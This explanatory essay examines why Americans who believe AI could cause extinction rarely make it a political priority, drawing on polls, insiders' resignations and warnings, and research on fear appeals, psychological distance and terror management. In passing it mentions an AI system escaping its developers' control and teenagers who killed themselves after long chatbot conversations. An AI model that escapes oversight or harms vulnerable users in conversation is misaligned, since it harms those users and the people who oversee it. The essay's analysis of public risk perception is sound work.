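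Existing polling data may provide a better answer. If a large survey on AI was under way on 8 September, researchers could compare people who answered in the days before the posts with those who answered in the days after, adjusting for differences between early and late responders. Political scientists have used this method to study terrorist attacks. The comparison would have to stop after a few days, before Amodei's essay and President Trump's reply were also in the news.

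### Confession or sales pitch?

About half of respondents in the Public First poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products look powerful or important. Critics also say that talk of extinction can raise a company's valuation and lead to rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

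Coxon's own case fits the marketing theory badly. Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before they owned any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. Mills reports Coxon's argument that this left nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, a previous employer, and a resignation with over 100 million views can bring fame, invitations and job offers. Still, anyone who wanted to profit from hype about AI could have made more money by staying two more months.

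Suppose, in the earlier example, that one in twenty sincerely frightened researchers would give up their shares to speak out, but only one in a thousand of those who just wanted publicity would. Learning that a researcher had given up shares would then multiply the odds of sincerity by 50, so a listener who began at even odds would become 98% confident that the researcher was sincere. The listener's estimate of the danger would rise from 26% to almost 43%, nearly as high as if the researcher were certainly sincere. A larger sacrifice could raise it very little further, because a sacrifice is evidence that the speaker believes the warning, not that the warning is right.

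The strength of a resignation as evidence also depends on how many people could have resigned and didn't. If AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each has a one in a thousand chance of quitting with a public warning in a given year even when the danger is small, the chance of at least one such resignation is over 99%, so the public was likely to hear from somebody like Coxon either way. The support from Hubinger and Marks suggests that Coxon wasn't an eccentric, but it is limited evidence because they kept their jobs and because colleagues at one company share meetings, data and opinions. People who were already afraid of AI may also have been more likely to join Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution.

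The theory that warnings are marketing is most plausible when the warning is vague and flattering, as when an executive hints that the next model is almost too powerful to release. It is a weaker explanation for Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for the central problem. If an engineer at an aircraft manufacturer announced that its next plane had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, that would not help sales. The comparison is imperfect because investors may take a similar warning about AI as a promise of enormous power.

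Insiders have reasons to play down the danger too. People who think their work might kill everyone have to justify continuing it to themselves, and Coxon claimed that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. VandeHei and Allen spoke with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened, but said the warnings were impossible to validate. An anonymous survey of everyone at the companies, run by an outside body, would be better evidence than any number of posts, because it would include people who are not worried and let those who are say so without consequences.

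Judging by the evidence so far, the insiders probably believe what they say. Whether they are right depends on arguments and test results that outsiders have only partly seen. Other experts with no shares in an AI company still disagree about those arguments and results.

Americans seem able to believe a warning without trusting the people who give it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none), and nearly as many were worried about human survival. Distrust may even add to the worry, because people who distrust those in charge of a dangerous technology have another reason to fear it, whether or not the warnings are sincere.

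### Warnings with a date

Coxon's warning came with a deadline, the end of the decade. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, many people will remember the warning as a false alarm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier tornado warnings had proved false, presumably because residents had learned to ignore warnings.

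A decade without a catastrophe would be a much weaker reason to ignore Hubinger, who gave a probability, because that outcome is almost as likely with a 10% risk as with a far smaller one. Most people will probably judge the forecast more harshly, because "It could kill us all by the end of the decade" is easier to remember than the number that went with it.

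## From concern to priority and action

In a national poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues (The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

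It follows that only about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably end humanity and made it a top issue. About 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding (the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%), but roughly nine in ten of those who expected extinction considered two other issues more important. Most of the voters who made AI a top issue didn't expect extinction, so they presumably had other worries about it, such as jobs.

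Voters could name only two issues, so an issue could matter to them and still go unmentioned. If every voter named two, AI got 6 out of every 200 mentions. Some voters may also have left AI out because they expect extinction only in several centuries, or because they name only issues on which the parties clearly differ. The poll also came before the news of the Hugging Face attack and the warnings of September 2026, so AI may rank higher now. But the result fits the low priority that Americans gave to extinction in the survey by Coleman and colleagues. There are several theories about why people who accept a warning don't act on it, and they imply different remedies.

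### Fear and helplessness

The communication researcher Kim Witte argued that frightening people works only if they also believe they can do something about the danger. Witte first set out this theory, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), and applied it to environmental and technological hazards in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

In the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. If it seems serious, they become afraid and go on to judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

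People who think they can avert a threat try to control the danger, as when someone worried about skin cancer buys and uses sunscreen. People who think they can't avert it try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the warning is manipulative. At what Witte calls the critical point, the perceived threat begins to outweigh people's confidence that they can avert it. A more frightening message makes people more likely to act below that point and less likely to act above it.

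The model therefore predicts inaction both when people don't feel threatened and when they see a threat as terrible but don't know what they could do about it. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer, is an example of the first. In 1988 American health officials advised 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they didn't think the gas threatened them. Nuclear accidents are an example of the second. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments tried to reassure the public that their reactors were safe. But in a French poll near two nuclear sites, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

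Voters who expect AI to end humanity could be in the same position as the reactor's neighbours. According to the model, they will put AI out of their minds if they feel helpless, and so would not list it as a priority. But the model fits political dangers less well than medical ones. Witte counts angry protest, like denial, as a way of controlling fear, yet protest may be the most useful thing an ordinary person can do about a danger that only governments and companies can reduce.

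### What fear appeals achieve

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 comparisons, with 27,372 participants, between people who saw a frightening message and people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. A randomly chosen person who saw one would therefore score higher than one who didn't about 58% of the time.

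Messages that included a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of messages without one, which supports part of Witte's model. But messages without such a statement still worked, although the strictest version of the model predicts that they backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which messages reliably backfired on average. In 21 comparisons, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, which suggests that beyond some point extra fear neither helps nor hurts.

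An average effect can hide cases where a message backfires. One small study in the analysis urged people with bulimia to seek help. A frightening message that presented getting help as easy worked very well (an effect of 1.40 standard deviations), but one that presented it as hard backfired (−0.60). Each comparison had only 22 people, so the exact figures mean little. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a different kind of backfire. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of children sick with vaccine-preventable diseases, and the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

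Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the two kinds of efficacy, but Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated them. They used 158 comparisons and left out attitudes, so their results cover only what people intended to do or did. Effects are in standard deviations:

| Statement in the message | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
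| Either kind (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| "This response works" (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| "You can do it" (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Telling people that the recommended action works seems to help, but telling them that they can take it doesn't seem to. This evidence is weaker than a direct experiment would provide, because the messages with and without each statement mostly came from different studies on different subjects. Only one study varied the two statements independently.

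A bigger difficulty is that about 80% of these messages were about health. In the 11 comparisons on environmental or social problems, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. A tetanus jab protects the person who gets it, but no individual can stop climate change or make AI safe, so the actions recommended in messages about these risks are less convincing. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect of 0.24 for environmental or social topics, but they also counted attitudes, which are easier to change than behaviour.

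Even for health, there is little evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

Few voters make AI a priority, but this doesn't seem to be because they think nothing can be done. Nearly all the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues asked thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 84% of likely voters agreed that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). People can believe all this and still doubt that their own vote or letter would matter. Researchers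 could test this by asking people who expect extinction whether they think anything would prevent it, and whether they could help make that happen.

A campaigner applying these findings would add a solution to the warning, but an honest message about AI can't promise as much as one about tetanus. Hubinger admitted in September that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The campaigner can still say that a particular law would slow development or force companies to run tests, if that is true, and let people judge whether that is enough.

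### Does the danger feel too far away?

Another explanation is psychological distance, meaning how remote an event feels because it is far off in time or place, would happen to other people, or seems unlikely. According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about distant events in abstract terms and about close ones in concrete detail. For example, someone planning a holiday a year ahead thinks about rest and adventure, but the night before leaving they think about what to pack. If a catastrophe feels distant, people may agree in principle that preventing it is important without thinking of anything specific they could do about it now.

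Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the research and found little support for the idea that distance is a main reason for inaction on climate change. Opinion polls show that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it feel closer doesn't reliably make people do more. For years, many climate campaigners had assumed otherwise and tried to bring the problem closer, for instance by describing its local effects.

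Distance also doesn't easily explain why voters in the American poll rank AI low. Extinction would reach every place and include everyone a voter loves, so it can't be physically or socially distant. Voters who think extinction is likely don't see it as distant in likelihood either, so the only kind of distance left is time. Pollsters could test this by asking voters when they expect extinction. If those who say 2035 rank AI as low as those who say 2300, distance in time isn't the reason either.

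### Eleven messages in 63 countries

The largest test of ways to make people act on a global danger is a trial of climate messages with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) asked experts to propose messages and short exercises, chose 11, and randomly assigned each participant to one of them or to a control group that read a passage of literature.

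The researchers measured four outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. They could then do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, the researchers paid for a tree. These were the best results for each outcome:

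| Outcome | Most effective approach | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotions | 12.1% more sharing |
| Pages of the tree task | None | No approach beat the control |

No approach had the largest effect on more than one outcome. Making climate change feel closer increased belief the most, which gives some support to distance theory, but it also reduced the number of trees people planted. Writing a letter to the future and evoking negative emotions also reduced tree planting. If the researchers had measured only belief, they would have recommended a message that led people to plant fewer trees.

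The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience with the survey rather than become less willing to act. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the shorter approaches appeared to increase planting, including a message about the scientific consensus. They had not planned this analysis and describe it as exploratory. Outside experiments, too, time spent reading about a danger leaves less time to do something about it.

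Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, so it had little room to rise. Arousing negative emotions lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief was low or moderate, although it made even many sceptics more willing to share information. An alarming post about AI could similarly spread widely while reducing doubters' support for the policies it recommends.

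Approaches that have worked in one country may fail elsewhere. Messages about what other people are doing have often changed behaviour in American studies. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* tested three such messages across many countries. None raised belief in climate change, and one inviting people to work together reduced tree planting.

### Is there a limit to worry?

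Voters may also care about AI but be too worried about other problems to worry about it. Elke Weber popularised the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so becoming more worried about one danger makes them less worried about others. If this is right, a recession or a war could make people worry less about AI without making them think it is any safer.

COVID-19 gave almost everyone a new worry at once, which made it a good test of whether new worries displace old ones. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. A 2023 study by Matthew Sisco, Weber and others found that as COVID-19 spread, people paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about it. People who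 worried more about the virus also tended to worry more about the climate.

People can be worried about ten things at once, but the poll of American voters had only two places on its list. AI can therefore fail to become a priority even if nothing reduces concern about it. A campaign that made everyone more worried about AI would move it up the list only if AI overtook another issue, such as the cost of living.

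In a related dispute among people who work on AI, some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and replies that people can care about both.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe,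 but no less concerned about present harms. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, people remained much more worried about present harms than about future catastrophes, even after reading the headlines about catastrophe.

The experiments had so many participants that they should have detected any distraction effect unless it was small. But each person read only a few headlines, so the experiments can't show what happens when extinction dominates the news for a month. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't show what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government department with 20 staff, for example, can't assign all of them to both problems. The critics could therefore be right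 that institutions get distracted, even if they are wrong about the public.

Greater concern about present harms may partly explain the puzzle. If voters who fear extinction worry even more about their jobs or their children's schooling, they will list those first.

### Jobs, children and extinction

People may give priority to dangers they can connect to their own lives. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, voters opposed bans on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries most exposed to AI. The magazine's Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects.

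The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues supports this view. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The team works for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a European think tank. Campaigners may have chosen the messages or interpreted the results to suit a strategy they already favoured. But they believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

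The outcome they measured is a more serious problem. They say the test shows which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. But respondents only compared messages, and nobody signed anything. This method ranks messages precisely, since each one appeared about 3,500 times, but it can't show whether even the top message would get anyone to act. The lowest-ranked message could also be quite compelling, because one message in every set has to come last.

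In the team's own focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter, which is a reason to doubt the winning theme. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who reads a compelling message about automation may therefore sign up for an evening course instead of writing to Congress. In Witte's model, this counts as controlling the danger, though not in the way the campaigners want.

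Data on internet searches come closer to measuring action, because people choose to search without a researcher asking them to. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after well-known scientists warned of it. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. However, a search takes little effort, and other news could have contributed to the rise.

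Even if everyday harms mobilise people, the result may not reduce the risk of catastrophe. A law that keeps children off companion chatbots would not stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control. The campaigners hope that once AI matters to voters, politicians will become willing to deal with its other risks. That could happen, but voters might also lose interest once they get the law they asked for.

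### Do reminders of death make people tune out?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail. People underestimate exponential growth, they engage less with things they can't relate to themselves, and they avoid reminders of death. The last reason comes from terror management theory, which holds that thinking about death creates anxiety. People then protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or by clinging more tightly to their existing values and self-esteem. The team concludes that most people will probably dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

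Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions of this theory. The messages in 89 of their 248 comparisons used the word "death". If such reminders made people tune out, those messages should have had little effect or backfired, at least at first. These are the average effects, in standard deviations, according to how long afterwards the researchers measured them:

| When measured | Message mentioned death | Message didn't |
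|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| After more than 14 days | 0.35 | 0.46 |

(The table leaves out the period in between, for which there were only five comparisons with messages that mentioned death.)

Messages that mentioned death worked both immediately and later, so people were not tuning them out. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that none of the theory's predictions held. But they judged this mainly by whether the margins of error overlapped, which is a strict standard because two averages can differ reliably even when their margins overlap slightly. On the same day, messages that mentioned death had about half the effect of the others. If mentioning death made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The gap is only a hint, because this is one of several possible comparisons and the messages also differed in subject. But it is consistent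 with the idea that mentioning death reduces a message's effect at first without eliminating it, which is a weaker claim than the campaigners make.

There is also reason to doubt the theory itself. In one of its classic experiments, Americans who had written about their own death became more favourable to a pro-American essay. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories at once and found little evidence of the effect.

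There was also no clear sign in 2026 that people stopped paying attention. Coxon's post about AI killing everyone reached a huge audience, and the people who heard Soares at Harvard became more worried on average. We can't learn from either case about people who avoid such messages, because they wouldn't have opened the post or attended the talk. A researcher could study them by offering people a choice of headlines, some of which mention death, and recording which ones they click.

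Messages about extinction may have come last in the message test simply because respondents thought extinction was unlikely, or because one sentence gave them too little information to believe it. A message about losing a job needs no explanation because people already know how that happens.

### Beliefs too loose to act on

All these theories assume that the 27% really believe AI is likely to end humanity. Some of those respondents may have had no firm opinion until the pollster asked.

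The political scientist Philip Converse raised this possibility about survey answers in general in the 1960s. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many people's answers changed back and forth with no apparent pattern. Converse concluded that a large share of the public had no real opinion on some of these questions and answered more or less at random. Critics such as Christopher Achen replied in the 1970s that vague questions could produce much of this instability, even among people with stable views.

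Asking the same voters twice whether extinction is likely would help show how many hold a firm view. Suppose 27% say it is likely in June and 27% in July, but only 18% say so both times. Under Converse's simplest model, in which some people hold a view firmly and the rest answer at random, about 17% of voters would be firm believers, and everyone else would have about a one in eight chance of saying "likely" on any given day. The two polls would show identical totals even though a third of those who said "likely" in June gave a different answer in July. The model gives only a rough estimate because some of those people might have changed their minds for good reasons or been close to the borderline both times.

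Answers that change with the wording of a question often, but not always, indicate weak opinions. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was to build it with safeguards. That drop is a sensible response to a better alternative. The institute also asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Those questions described different policies, so the range can't be entirely due to wording. The results suggest that most voters favour some oversight but haven't settled on what kind.

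Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, made a similar point about its finding that voters would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm. People who say yes may be thinking of $15,000 a year or of $50,000, and many haven't worked out what the policy would involve. People who say extinction is likely may not have thought it through either. The respondents who gave 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another show how much estimates of the risk can change with the response format.

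A loosely held belief can still become important. Jain compared AI with abortion in the United States. Polls had long shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans when the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.

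People who firmly believe that the world may end soon have less reason to save for retirement. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod reported that Americans had saved less in periods when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. This is weak evidence because many other things affect saving, but it suggests that fear of a catastrophe can influence private behaviour that people don't usually consider political. Researchers could look for the same pattern among people who expect AI to end humanity.

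A quicker test would give each respondent $10 at the end of a survey and let them keep it or donate any of it to one of several causes, including one that works on AI safety. If people who call extinction likely gave no more to that cause than people who call it unlikely, either they don't hold the belief firmly or they don't think the money would help. Asking them afterwards whether they thought it would help could show which.
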